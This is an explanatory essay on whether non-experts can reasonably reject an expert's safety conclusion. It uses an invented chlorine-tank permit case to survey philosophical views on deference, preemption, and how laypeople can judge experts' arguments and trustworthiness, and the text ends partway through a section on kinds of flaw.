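# Can non-experts reject an expert's safety conclusion because its premises are implausible?

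## What does it mean to reject an expert's safety conclusion?

A safety conclusion is an expert's statement that the risk from some activity is absent, very low or acceptable. For example, an engineer may conclude that a dam will hold, a toxicologist that a food additive is harmless, or an AI developer that its own model is fit for release. The people who have to act on these conclusions mostly lack the expert's training. A lay assessor is someone who must judge an expert's claim without expertise in that field, such as a judge, a legislator, a citizen or a reviewer from another discipline. Whether lay assessors may reasonably reject a safety conclusion because its reasoning looks wrong is a question in epistemology, the theory of knowledge and reasonable belief. Philosophers have debated versions of this question since Plato.

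An invented case shows what can look wrong. A water company asks the town council to renew its permit for a tank of liquid chlorine, which turns into a poisonous gas when it escapes. The company's engineer sends a report with four premises, a premise being a statement that the arguer takes as given and draws the conclusion from:

1. Chlorine can escape from the tank only if the outlet valve fails.
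2. The outlet valve has worked for two years without a failure.
3. If chlorine does escape, an operator at the works will stop the flow within one minute, at any hour.
4. To limit the staff's exposure, the works stands empty between midnight and six in the morning.

Therefore the risk is very low.

Premises 3 and 4 contradict each other, because nobody can be there to stop the flow at two in the morning if the works is empty. A reader can notice this without knowing any chemistry. At least one of the premises must be false, but we can't tell which from the contradiction alone.

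Premise 1, that the tank can leak in only one way, is implausible but could be true. Pipes corrode, welds crack and lorries hit tanks, so most tanks can leak in more than one way. But the engineer may know that this one sits inside a second, sealed tank, and a councillor who has never seen a chlorine store can't rule that out.

Premise 2 may be true and still not support the conclusion, because two years without a failure don't show that the risk is very low. A bad valve with a one-in-ten chance of failing in any year has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 chance of lasting two years, so about four in five such valves would also show no failures.

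An argument is unsound if it has a false premise or a step that does not follow, but its conclusion may still be true. For example, the tank might hold so little chlorine that a complete release would hurt nobody beyond the fence, a fact the engineer did not think to mention.

Real arguments of this kind are longer, and in several industries they take the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. The UK Ministry of Defence wants the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". One purpose of the case, under the ministry's guidance, is to document that all identified risks are tolerable and as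 low as reasonably practicable (ASEMS, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report*, 2024). A system can therefore count as safe and still carry some risk, and somebody has to decide how much to tolerate. Technical training gives no special authority over that decision. In an example from Worsnip's *Deference to Experts*, an epidemiologist knows how a virus spreads but is no better placed than others to weigh infection against the harm of isolation.

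### Who counts as an expert

A person can have a reputation as an expert without being one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, required an expert to have a substantial body of true beliefs about a field and the ability to work out true answers to new questions in it. Grundmann, in his later *Experts*, tests this kind of definition with the example of Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician for a friend, who immediately answers anything he asks. Max can therefore give true answers to almost any mathematical question, but he is clearly not a mathematician. Grundmann's own definition requires more evidence about the field than most people have, better reasoning from that evidence, and a level of competence that is good enough in absolute terms. The last condition excludes the phrenologist Franz Gall, because nobody can competently read character from the shape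 of a skull, however much they know about phrenology.

Expertise comes in degrees, and Goldman adds that being a novice does too. A retired plumber on the council knows more about valves than a bookkeeper on the same council. Expertise is also limited to a field. The engineer is an expert on the valve, but people who study human performance are better placed to judge whether a tired operator reacts within a minute, and the works manager knows the night rota better than either. One report can therefore contain both expert judgments and a layperson's guesses.

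The same is true within the sciences. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none of them could have made the revisions to theory that the result might require. Hardwig concludes that an expert is an expert partly because he so often takes the layman's role within his own field.

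Worsnip describes a dilemma for a lay assessor trying to identify experts. If "expert" means someone with the public standing of an expert, experts are easy to find, but some of them do not deserve belief. If it means someone who reliably gets things right, experts do deserve belief, but finding them requires checking their past answers, which a lay assessor usually lacks the knowledge to do. Advice to defer, meaning to believe something because an expert says it instead of on one's own assessment of the evidence, is therefore either unsafe or hard to follow, depending on the definition. As a compromise, Worsnip tentatively suggests treating people with the standing of experts as experts unless there are strong reasons to think them unreliable.

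### Five meanings of "reject"

A councillor who says "I reject this report" could mean that the argument is unsound, that she is suspending judgment about the tank, that the tank is dangerous, that she has stopped trusting the engineer, or that the company cannot have its permit. People switch between these positions in a single speech, even though each needs different grounds.

To find the argument unsound, she only needs a fault in its premises or its steps, and the conflict between premises 3 and 4 is enough. But that fault doesn't show that the tank is unsafe or that the engineer is incompetent. Grundmann mentions the Indian mathematician Ramanujan, who reached correct solutions to many hard problems without having proofs of them. An engineer who has spent thirty years around chlorine tanks may likewise judge their safety well, even if the written argument is poor.

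A bad argument is not enough to justify suspending judgment, because the non-expert usually has other evidence. The engineer's opinion is itself some evidence, since, as Worsnip notes, when a reliable person says that something is so, that is a reason to think it so. An inspector may have passed the tank last spring, and a hundred tanks of the same design may have run for decades. The failure of the written argument leaves her without a view only if such support is missing or too weak. She can also suspend judgment without finding fault in any argument, when experts disagree among themselves. Worsnip reports the philosopher Michael Huemer's case for doing so, which is that if the specialists together have not settled a question, an outsider has even less reason to expect to settle it alone.

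The claim that the tank is dangerous is a positive one, and it needs evidence about chlorine, steel and wind, such as a corroded seam or a record of leaks at similar works. The contradiction in the report is not direct evidence of danger, but it could lead the councillor to some. If she looks into it and finds that premise 4 is the true one, she will have learned that a leak at two in the morning could run for four hours. She might also reject one expert's safety conclusion because she defers to another expert. Hardwig opens with a list of things he believes without possessing the evidence, and one of them is that nuclear power plants are not safe enough.

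To stop trusting the engineer, the councillor needs reasons that concern the engineer. Hardwig allows several: a stake in the outcome, lying, refusing to admit mistakes, covering for colleagues, and giving way to pressure from the profession. Worsnip adds that a person who distrusts experts needs good evidence for the theory that they are biased, not just a suspicion. The company pays this engineer, which is some evidence of bias, but not proof. Losing trust in the engineer has a wider effect than finding a fault in one argument, since it lowers the weight of everything else the engineer has signed. But the loss of trust can be partial. *Expert authority and its assessment* (2025) distinguishes being an expert from having authority on a particular question, which depends on how well-founded the expert's belief about that question is. The councillor could still trust the engineer about pumps.

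Residents of Love Canal, a neighbourhood beside a buried chemical dump in Niagara Falls, New York, lost trust in scientists who repeatedly assured them that their homes were safe. According to *When is it rational to distrust scientists* (2026), the residents had good reason for their distrust, and its source was either irrationality on the scientists' part or a difference in values. If the difference is in values, a resident can accept all of the scientists' numbers and still reject the word "safe", because the two sides disagree about whether a family should live with the risk.

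Refusing permission is an act, and a council may base it partly on what is at stake and who has to prove what. It may therefore turn the company down even if it thinks the tank is probably safe.

A person can reject a safety conclusion in some of these five ways and not others, even at a single meeting. For example, a councillor may find the report unsound but trust the engineer, believe from last spring's inspection that the tank is safe, and still vote to withhold the permit until someone fixes the problems with the night shift.

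### The puzzle

Suppose the engineer now answers the council. The tank does sit inside a second, sealed one, as anyone in the trade would have guessed from the model number. The valve with the two-year record is one of thousands in service. The company uses "the works" to include a control room across the road, which operators staff all night, and the building that stands empty is the chlorine store. Each reply, if true, removes an objection that had looked good, but the councillors cannot easily tell whether the engineer is bluffing. Even the contradiction, which had seemed to need no expertise to spot, depends on what the company means by "the works".

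So someone who lacks the knowledge to build an argument may also lack the knowledge to fault it. A lay assessor may think the reasoning has a gap when they don't know enough to follow it. But if lay assessors accept whatever the expert says, they have no defence against an incompetent expert or a competent one's mistake. The council would have approved the same report even if the tank had been about to burst. Willard (1990), in *Authority*, described this difficulty in public decisions. Officials cannot avoid depending on expert testimony, but deferring to it closes off debate, and telling everyone to master every complex field would not solve the problem.

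Plato's *Charmides* contains an early form of the problem. Critias defines temperance as a "science of science", a knowledge whose only object is knowledge itself, and Socrates asks what good such a thing would do. He reasons that to find out whether a man is really a doctor, one must check whether what he says about health and disease is true and what he does about them is right. Only someone with medical knowledge can make that check, so a person who knew only about knowledge could not tell the doctor from the pretender.

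The argument depends on Critias' odd definition, and Tsouna (2022), in *The Argument from Benefit*, reads it as an attack on that definition, so it doesn't prove that laypeople can never recognise a quack. Both halves of the puzzle do appear in Plato's dialogue, however. Socrates insists that what matters is whether a saying is true, regardless of who said it. Critias soon replies, in effect, that a listener's failure to understand a saying does not show that its author didn't understand it.

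In *Politics*, Aristotle considers the objection that only physicians should call physicians to account, and that the same holds in every profession. He replies that the makers of some things are not their only or best judges. For example, the person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook. This reasoning works for dinners but much less well for rare disasters, because the guest tastes the food the same evening, while residents beside a tank with a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a lethal leak will have an ordinary year 999 times in a thousand. Several centuries later, Augustine argued in *On the Profit of Believing* that a man can recognise gold without owning any, but only a mind that already has wisdom can recognise it. He asked how fools could then find the wise man among all those who claim to be wise.

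Hardwig gave the problem its modern form in 1985 and sided firmly with the expert. He argues that anyone in a complex society believes far more than they could check in a lifetime. Either most of those beliefs are irrational, or a person can have good reason to believe something because they have good reason to think someone else has the evidence. Hardwig accepts the second option. In his view, a layperson may raise objections, and occasionally one may be devastating, but only people with the expert's training can judge accurately whether it is. The layperson must therefore let the expert dismiss the objection, even if it still seems good to the layperson. Asking the right questions might expose only a few of the more obvious quacks, and asking a second expert about the first just makes the layperson dependent on the second. Some later philosophers go further and hold that the expert's judgment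 replaces the layperson's own reasons, a view called preemption.

Hardwig admits that people who follow this advice will sometimes believe a phoney, or an honest expert who is mistaken. He thinks the alternative is worse, because someone who tried to think everything through alone would end up with crude and untested beliefs. This is a persuasive argument against relying only on one's own judgement, but it is less persuasive against raising a single, specific doubt, such as asking who is on duty at two in the morning before believing the engineer's report. Goldman also thought that Hardwig had conceded too much, because if trust in experts is simply blind, as Hardwig's account implies, laypeople seem to have no rational justification for it. Goldman looked instead for signs, such as an expert's interests and track record, that a novice could use to choose between rival experts.

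That proposal hasn't solved the puzzle either. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that Goldman's signs are the right ones but argues that reading them properly takes expertise. For instance, agreement among scientists counts for less if they have merely copied one another, and judging how much copying is too much requires knowing the field. Levy grants in a footnote, however, that choosing between competing answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out, because the person choosing can build on whatever the rival experts agree about.

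## Should a non-expert's own reasons count once an expert has spoken?

Suppose the councillor has good reason to think the engineer is competent and honest, and the engineer tells her that the tank is safe. She still has her own reasons to doubt it, for instance that the tank looks rusty and stands close to the road. Philosophers disagree about whether those reasons should affect what she believes.

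On the weighing view, a non-expert's own reasons still count after an expert has spoken. The engineer's opinion is strong evidence, which the councillor adds to whatever else she knows, and it usually outweighs the rest. Grundmann (2021), in *Preemptive Authority*, attributes this view to Elizabeth Fricker and Jennifer Lackey, among others. Fricker defines an expert relative to the listener, as someone with a "superior ability to determine the truth". That superiority gives the expert's word more weight, but the listener's other evidence still counts. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, describes the expert as an advisor and uses the courtroom as a model. Jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and reach a verdict on all the evidence, and they would have little left to decide if the experts' testimony settled the matter.

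The rival view, preemption, is that the councillor should set aside her own reasons about the tank. Linda Zagzebski defended this view in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012), building on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Jäger (2022), in a survey also titled *Epistemic Authority*, quotes her thesis that the authority's belief is a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". Zagzebski's example is a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver still knows that she is late and that a ticket would be expensive, but she doesn't weigh either fact. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, explains that she meant her 2012 book to defend belief on authority, including the teaching authority of the Catholic Church, to people who value their autonomy.

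The two views often support the same belief. They support different beliefs when the layperson has strong reasons of their own against the expert's conclusion.

### Why adding a reason can make a belief worse

Raz's argument for preemption is based on track records. Suppose the engineer answers 90% of yes-or-no questions about tanks correctly and the councillor 60%, and that their mistakes are independent. The engineer is right and the councillor wrong on 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of the questions, and the reverse is true on 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. So when they disagree, the engineer is right six times out of seven, and the councillor does best by never overruling him. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and the subject must predict the next colour. Rats pick green every time and score 75%, while people tend to pick green about three times in four and score only 0.75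 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%.

Lackey replies that the councillor would get the same record by giving the engineer's word so much weight that it always won. Track records may therefore favour following the expert, but they don't show that the councillor's other reasons count for nothing. Lackey also denies that always following the expert is the best policy, since a layperson could make an exception when she is certain that the expert is wrong. If the councillor is right 99% of the time when she is certain, and the engineer is still right 90% of the time on those questions, she would be right in eleven out of twelve disagreements. Whether to allow such exceptions therefore depends on whether a layperson's certainty is that reliable, which Grundmann doubts.

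His own argument doesn't rely on past successes. It concerns only domain-specific reasons, meaning reasons whose assessment takes the expert's own methods and training, such as a view about what rust does to steel. It has two premises:

1. If a layperson considers domain-specific evidence that the expert has already considered, in addition to the expert's judgment, her resulting judgment will differ from the expert's.
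2. If her judgment differs from the expert's under these conditions, it will most likely be irrational.

Therefore, a layperson who adds such evidence to the expert's judgment will most likely form an irrational belief. The argument is valid, so a critic has to deny one of the premises.

Premise 1 is easiest to see with degrees of confidence. If the engineer is 99% confident and the councillor gives any weight to the rust, she will end up with a different number. Premise 2 assumes that the engineer has already considered the rust, along with much else, and is better at judging what the evidence as a whole supports. If so, the councillor's number is probably worse than the engineer's.

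Grundmann attaches three conditions. The layperson must have no reason to believe that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert's judgment rests on reasons outside the expert's domain, or that the same evidence permits more than one rational answer.

The councillor can go wrong by double counting, or using the same piece of evidence twice. Say that one in eleven tanks of this age has a serious crack, so the odds are 10 to 1 against a crack. Rust on the outside is five times as common on cracked tanks as on sound ones, which lowers the odds to 2 to 1. The engineer then scans the steel with ultrasound and gets a clean result, which is fifty times as common with sound tanks as with cracked ones. If the rust and the scan are independent signs, the odds rise to 100 to 1, and the engineer reports a chance of about 1% that the tank is cracked. The councillor remembers the rust,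 which this figure already takes into account, and divides the odds by five again. She ends up at 20 to 1, a chance of nearly 5%.

The same numbers show why the condition about unshared evidence matters. If the rust had appeared after the engineer's visit, the engineer's odds against a crack would have been 500 to 1, and the councillor would be right to lower them to 100 to 1. If she deferred completely, she would put the chance of a crack at 0.2% when the evidence supports 1%.

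Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, explain preemption as a case of the more familiar idea of undercutting defeat. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that some evidence does not support a belief, without being a reason to think the belief false. Grundmann's example is Fred, who sees some widgets that look red and then hears from a trustworthy colleague that a red lamp is shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but their looking red no longer supports this. Constantin and Grundmann argue that an expert's opinion does the same to a layperson's evidence, because it gives her reason to believe that someone has already evaluated that evidence better than she can.

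A careful non-expert can avoid double counting without a special theory of authority, however. If the councillor knows that the engineer's 1% estimate already accounts for the rust, she can give the rust no further weight. Jäger reports Katherine Dormandy's argument that an expert's word and a good reason of one's own together support a belief better than the expert's word alone. This is true unless the expert has already taken that reason fully into account.

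Jäger doubts that experts have usually considered everything the layperson knows. He retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight that would pass its first point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, said 5,500 feet was enough, named a different route and took off without giving a reason. Bocheński followed. Jäger takes the story to suggest that the pupil had good reasons the instructor didn't know. In *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz argue more generally against preemption. They start with the formal model behind Constantin and Grundmann's view, add assumptions from reliabilism (the theory that justified beliefs come from reliable methods), and derive that preemption is false.

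There is also a practical case for preemption, which Worsnip sets out. A perfect reasoner could give the expert's view a lot of weight and her own assessment just a little. Real people overrate their own judgment, so they may do better by leaving it out, especially when a perfect reasoner's own assessment would barely change her conclusion. This seems right for many technical questions. But it is a weaker claim than Grundmann's, because overconfident people could do better by ignoring their own reasons even if those reasons had some value.

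### The doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour

Zagzebski herself raised a case that is difficult for preemption. Suppose your physician prescribes 4,000 pills an hour and tells you never to stop taking them. Almost everyone would refuse. But if the physician's word has replaced all your own reasons about the pills, you seem to have no basis for refusing. Lackey adds the case of a churchgoer who regards her pastor as an authority on morality and is told by him that women are morally inferior to men. She has a great deal of evidence against this, but preemption would stop her from using any of it. On the weighing view, she can reject the claim because her evidence outweighs the pastor's word.

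Zagzebski replies that an outrageous claim can defeat your belief that the speaker is an authority. If a physician tells you to take an outrageous number of pills, you trust your belief that you shouldn't take so many more than you trust your judgment that the physician is a good guide to your health. You therefore stop treating the physician as an authority, and the physician's view no longer preempts your own reasons.

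Lackey finds this unsatisfactory for two reasons. First, Zagzebski has to grant that the churchgoer's belief is rational as long as the churchgoer still regards the pastor as an authority, and members of closed groups often keep trusting leaders who make such claims. Second, to decide that a claim is too absurd to come from an authority, you have to weigh it against what you already know.

Grundmann agrees with Zagzebski about preemption, but he too rejects her reply. Once Fred knows about the red lamp, the widgets' red appearance has no weight, so it doesn't help him to look again or to ask ten friends whether they look red. He would need information from another source, for example that the colleague was lying about the lamp. Similarly, a patient can't overturn the physician's word using medical beliefs that it has preempted. Grundmann thinks Zagzebski has treated these beliefs as if they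 were merely outweighed, in which case they would keep their weight and could still prevail when combined with other reasons. Preempted reasons have no weight to add.

In a footnote, he limits the full argument to cases where the layperson has strong reasons to regard someone as an expert. If her evidence of expertise is weak, such as second-hand or third-hand evidence, the expert's word is at most a partial defeater of her own reasons, and she may be able to reject an outrageous claim simply because it is outrageous. A council that knows the engineer only from a letterhead is in roughly this position.

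*Expert authority and its assessment* identifies a more general tension between using evidence to find out who the authorities are and then believing them on their authority. A layperson keeps receiving evidence about an expert after she decides to trust him. *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* raises a related objection to both the original and the later versions of preemption. An abusive doctor can tell a patient that his conduct is standard treatment, and a patient who sets aside her own sense that something is wrong loses her best warning. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, still partially defends preemption, in a narrower form that allows a layperson to disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases.

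### Reasons that survive preemption

Grundmann's own solution is that an expert's judgment preempts only domain-specific reasons. Domain-independent reasons, which a person can assess without the expert's training, still count in full. He describes three sources of such reasons: what other people think about the question, logic and the meanings of words, and knowledge from other disciplines.

He draws the boundaries of a domain by method, not subject. An astronomer can predict a comet's return much better than a layperson can, but when the comet is due, anyone with good eyesight can check whether it is there. Jäger finds an odd consequence in Constantin and Grundmann's version of this idea. If looking takes the question out of the astronomer's domain, the astronomer loses authority over it even when the layperson sees the comet exactly as predicted. That may be a fault in the definition of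 authority, but it hardly matters to lay assessors, who only need to be allowed to check the prediction for themselves.

Non-experts' opinions can carry a lot of weight when many of them agree. Grundmann imagines a sum that an expert gets right 90% of the time and ordinary people slightly more than half the time. If 1,000 ordinary people do the sum independently and all get the same answer, their agreement outweighs the expert's answer. On a yes-or-no question, 55 people who all agree would be enough if each is right 51% of the time, because (0.51/0.49)<sup>55</sup> is just over 9 and the odds that the expert is right are 9 to 1. This doesn't hold for people who share the same misleading intuition, because their answers aren't independent.

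Grundmann tries out his answer on eight outrageous judgments.

| The expert's judgment | What a layperson can still use against it |
|---|---|
| A doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life | She would have heard of such prescriptions if other doctors gave them |
| A calculator displays 2 + 2 = 5 | Textbooks and mathematicians agree that the answer is 4 |
| A weather forecaster predicts a rain of potatoes | Wind is unlikely to pick up things that grow underground |
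| A pastor declares women morally inferior to men | Other moral authorities disagree |
| An AI researcher announces that knowledge has turned out false | By the meaning of the word, nobody can know something false |
| A philosopher denies that there are moral truths, numbers or experts | Most philosophers disagree, and an expert who denies that experts exist undermines her own authority |
| A friend divides a €242 restaurant bill among five people and gets €450 each | One person's share can't be larger than the whole bill |
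| A biologist holds a theory with an obvious contradiction in it | A contradictory theory can't be true |

According to Grundmann, the layperson can reject six of the eight without using preempted reasons. The exceptions are the doctor and the pastor, if the layperson lives in a community with no access to outside opinion. He accepts that, as a result, a patient there could rationally believe she should take the pills, though he allows that she might first need a second opinion because her life is at stake.

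The count seems slightly too high. The case against a philosopher who denies that there are numbers also depends on knowing what other philosophers think, so it would fail in an isolated community too. Jäger makes a broader version of this point about corrupted societies, where a bad authority may make no logical mistakes, contradict no other discipline and have no rivals. A layperson would then have no domain-independent reason to object.

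### Absurd claims that are true

Readers may feel that a theory must be wrong if it implies that anyone should take 4,000 pills an hour. Grundmann answers that letting people reject whatever sounds absurd would also cause problems, because experts say many true things that sound absurd.

The Monty Hall puzzle is an example. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors, which never hides the car, and offers the contestant the chance to switch to the remaining door. In the studies that Grundmann cites, about 85% of people don't switch, because the two closed doors seem equally good. But the first pick is right only a third of the time, so the car is behind the remaining door the other two-thirds of the time, and switching doubles the chance of winning. Even a large number of laypeople who agreed that switching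 doesn't help would be no evidence against a mathematician who said it does, since they would all be making the same mistake.

Einstein's claim about simultaneity is even harder to accept. According to relativity, whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on how the observer is moving, while everyday experience suggests that they either do or don't.

Grundmann's third example is closest to a safety question. The towers of the World Trade Center took 14 to 16 seconds to collapse in 2001, and an object dropped from the top would have taken about 9 seconds to reach the ground. Some people thought the difference was so small that only explosives on many floors could explain it. The television host Rosie O'Donnell said that both took nine seconds and called such a collapse physically impossible. But simulations showed that the actual collapse time was about what should be expected.

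This example is a problem for the idea that knowledge from other disciplines is exempt from preemption, because O'Donnell was also appealing to physics, as a layperson does when rejecting the rain of potatoes. Grundmann discusses a similar objection from Steffen Koch, that a first-rate meteorologist probably also knows more physics than the layperson. He replies that the layperson still knows what physicists think about flying potatoes. That is a good reply, but it replaces the layperson's own reason from physics with a reason about what physicists believe. A lay assessor who uses her own physics against an engineer should therefore check whether physicists agree with her.

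Grundmann accepts that, under normal conditions, a feeling of absurdity can be a reliable sign that a judgment is badly irrational. But expert claims often conflict with what laypeople already believe and are hard for them to take in, so he expects the feeling to be biased against experts. Millar describes the mechanism in *Epistemic Obligations of the Laity*. People automatically compare a new claim with their existing beliefs and tend to reject it if it conflicts with them. When they have no relevant beliefs, they tend to accept it. A layperson who relies on her sense of implausibility can therefore reject a surprising truth, or accept a false premise because it concerns something she has never thought about.

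### Contradictory and implausible safety reports

In the chlorine report, an operator is on hand within a minute at any hour, yet the works is empty at night. Both views allow the councillor to use this contradiction. On the weighing view, it counts against the argument and the care that went into it. On the preemption view, the councillor can still rely on it because the engineer has no special authority over logic. That would change if the expert were a logician. In another of Grundmann's examples, a student in an introductory logic course is sure that an argument is invalid, but his instructor tells him it is valid and has no time to explain. Grundmann thinks the student should believe her.

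It is less clear what the contradiction allows the councillor to reject. The biologist's theory contradicts itself, so it must be false. But the tank could still be safe even though the engineer's premises for saying so conflict. Strictly applied, preemption lets the councillor reject the written argument, while the engineer's verdict alone still preempts her opinions about rust and steel. But premise 2 of Grundmann's argument assumes that the expert has responded rationally to the evidence, and a contradiction is a reason to doubt this, though perhaps not to doubt the engineer about everything. Since authority can vary from question to question, as *Expert authority and its assessment* argues, the councillor can stop deferring about the night shift and still defer about the valve.

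The premise that chlorine can escape only through the outlet valve is merely implausible. A preemptionist councillor who has a hunch that tanks can leak in other ways must set it aside, because judging how tanks leak is the engineer's job. She may still use evidence that the engineer seems not to have had, such as a resident's photograph of a lorry scraping the tank last week. On the weighing view, she may also use the hunch, but must give it only as much weight as it deserves. If she has never seen a chlorine store, that may be almost none, and the two views then give nearly the same advice. Worsnip suggests that people below some threshold of competence do better not to assess technical evidence at all, and argues that this need not amount to irrationally ignoring it. The two views differ much more over the retired plumber on the council, because only the weighing view lets him use his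 hunches about valves, which are better than most people's but not as good as the engineer's.

Grundmann considers it atypical for his three conditions to fail, but they probably fail quite often for safety conclusions. The engineer's conclusion rests partly on staffing, human reaction times and a judgment about values, all of which lie outside the engineer's field. Neighbours may have seen things that the engineer has not. Serious leaks are rare, so two careful engineers can reach different figures from the same sparse accident record. Even if preemption is correct, it applies much better to the engineer's judgment of the steel than to the conclusion that the tank is safe.

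The views also lead to different expectations of the engineer. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. She has not seen the test results and knows this only because a competent colleague told her. Lackey thinks Matilda should not make the assertion, even though it is true and she knows it, because an expert has to be able to answer questions about her judgment. If experts were authorities in Zagzebski's sense, "because I said so" would be an acceptable answer. Grundmann also makes room for questions, but in his account the layperson first believes the expert and then works through the reasons to understand what she already believes. This order suits a student better than a councillor, who asks about the night shift partly to find out whether she should believe the report.

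Recent defenders of preemption have tried to leave more room for such questions. Grundmann (2026), in *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, answers ten common challenges to the view and aims to take the authority of experts seriously without exempting it from rational scrutiny by laypeople. According to the book's abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, expert testimony "partly preempts" critical reasoning, a more modest claim than Zagzebski's. By contrast, Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, argue that uncritical deference to authority is still irrational. They criticize Neil Levy's book *Bad Beliefs*, which prioritizes improving the information around people over improving their critical thinking.

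Part of the remaining dispute is empirical, because it depends on how often laypeople are right when they feel sure that an expert is wrong. Worsnip, Lane and Napolitano (2025) found in *Authority or Autonomy?* that philosophers had mostly studied how people ought to defer, while psychologists had mostly studied how people actually defer, with little work connecting the two.

Worsnip thinks Lackey's objection has more force against a single expert than against a broad consensus. One doctor might well prescribe 4,000 pills an hour because of madness or a writing error, but it is hard to imagine nearly all doctors doing so. If they did, it isn't obvious that a patient should refuse. So a councillor who finds it implausible that the tank can leak in only one way would do well to ask several other chlorine engineers.

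## Which parts of an expert's argument can a non-expert judge?

Suppose the council does ask a second chlorine engineer, and he thinks the tank is dangerous. The councillors now have two conflicting expert opinions and no training to help them choose. Goldman analysed this situation and divided an expert's statements into two kinds. An esoteric statement belongs to the field of expertise, and a novice can't tell from her own knowledge whether it is true. For most councillors, "Rust this deep doesn't weaken the steel" is esoteric. An exoteric statement lies outside the field, and a novice may be able to check it. "The works stands empty from midnight to six" is exoteric, because anyone can go there during those hours and check.

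Goldman also separates statements that a novice can't understand, usually because of their vocabulary, from statements that she understands but can't check. The premise that chlorine can escape only if the outlet valve fails is in plain English, so a councillor may not notice that it is a technical claim. A statement can also become exoteric with time. Today only an astronomer can say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check.

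An argument can persuade a novice directly or indirectly. In direct argumentative justification, she has good reason to believe the premises and to think they support the conclusion. Goldman expects this to be rare, because most premises in an expert's argument are esoteric and a novice would also struggle to judge how strongly they support the conclusion. In indirect argumentative justification, she infers from how the experts argue that one of them knows more. For example, the first engineer may answer every point the second makes, while the second leaves the first's points unanswered. The councillor can't tell whether the answers are correct, but the exchange is some evidence that the first engineer knows more. Goldman gives less weight to quick, smooth answers, because a well-coached witness can give them without knowing much.

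Goldman asked when a novice may accept an expert's conclusion. Finding a fault in the expert's argument takes less knowledge than that. If a report has twenty premises and nineteen of them are about metallurgy, a councillor who knows that the twentieth is false knows the argument is unsound. She may not know whether the fault matters, because the other nineteen might support the conclusion on their own.

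### Signs of a trustworthy expert

Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice can use to choose between experts:

1. the arguments they give for their own views and against their rivals'
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals of their expertise by third parties, including formal credentials
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

Agreement between experts is easy to overrate, because a second opinion adds support only if its author is more likely to agree when the first expert is right than when he is wrong. Suppose the first engineer approves 90% of safe tanks and 20% of dangerous ones. His approval multiplies the odds that a tank is safe by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. Approval from an independent engineer with the same record multiplies them by 4.5 again, to about 20 times the original odds. A junior colleague who signs whatever the first engineer signs adds nothing.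 Goldman shows that a colleague who sometimes refuses to sign may add nothing either. If he signs 80% of the first engineer's approvals, regardless of whether they are right, the two approvals together multiply the odds by (0.9 × 0.8)/(0.2 × 0.8), which is still 4.5.

A novice can often find out about an expert's interests more easily. Goldman cites a study by Friedberg and colleagues, which found that 38% of published nonprofit-sponsored reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He thinks track records may be the best evidence, but they are less useful for rare disasters. If an engineer has approved fifty tanks and none has leaked, he may be good or lucky. The council can learn more from his smaller predictions, such as when a pump will wear out, because it can check them within a year or two.

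Anderson's *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) gives a fuller checklist for citizens with a high-school education and access to the web. She ranks expertise on eight levels, from laypeople through scientists in other fields to the leaders of the field in question. Her signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, faked data, selective use of evidence and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. She also asks whether experts answer to other people who know the subject. Experts do badly on this test if they avoid peer review, hold well-known crackpot theories on other subjects, or repeat a publicly refuted claim without responding to the refutation, which she calls dialogic irrationality.

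Anderson illustrates the last failing with a person who denies evolution and says there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales. The denier repeats that there are no transitional fossils. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that this doesn't answer the palaeontologist. If the denier had instead said that two of the animals were reptiles, the statement would have been false, but the listener could not have faulted it for failing to respond to the evidence.

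Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until trustworthy experts reach a consensus and then to accept it, even if a few scientists dissent. She tested her checklist on climate change, using little more than Wikipedia and its links. She found a survey in which 97% of climatologists who actively published on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. An opposing petition had more than 31,000 signatures, but when *Scientific American* sampled 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science, it found one active researcher.

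Much of the checklist doesn't fit a single chlorine tank, because no journal publishes studies of it and there is no scientific consensus about it. But the councillor can still watch for dialogic irrationality. If she asks who is on duty at two in the morning, and the engineer's next draft repeats that an operator will stop the flow "at any hour" without mentioning that the works is empty then, she has some reason to trust the engineer less.

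### Five kinds of flaw

Most of these signs concern the expert, but a lay assessor who has a written safety report can also look for flaws in the argument itself. Some flaws take much less knowledge to see than others.

A contradiction takes the least expertise to judge. A councillor can be almost certain that the engineer's premises about the one-minute response and the empty works, as she understands them, are not both true. Any remaining doubt is about whether she has understood the words correctly.

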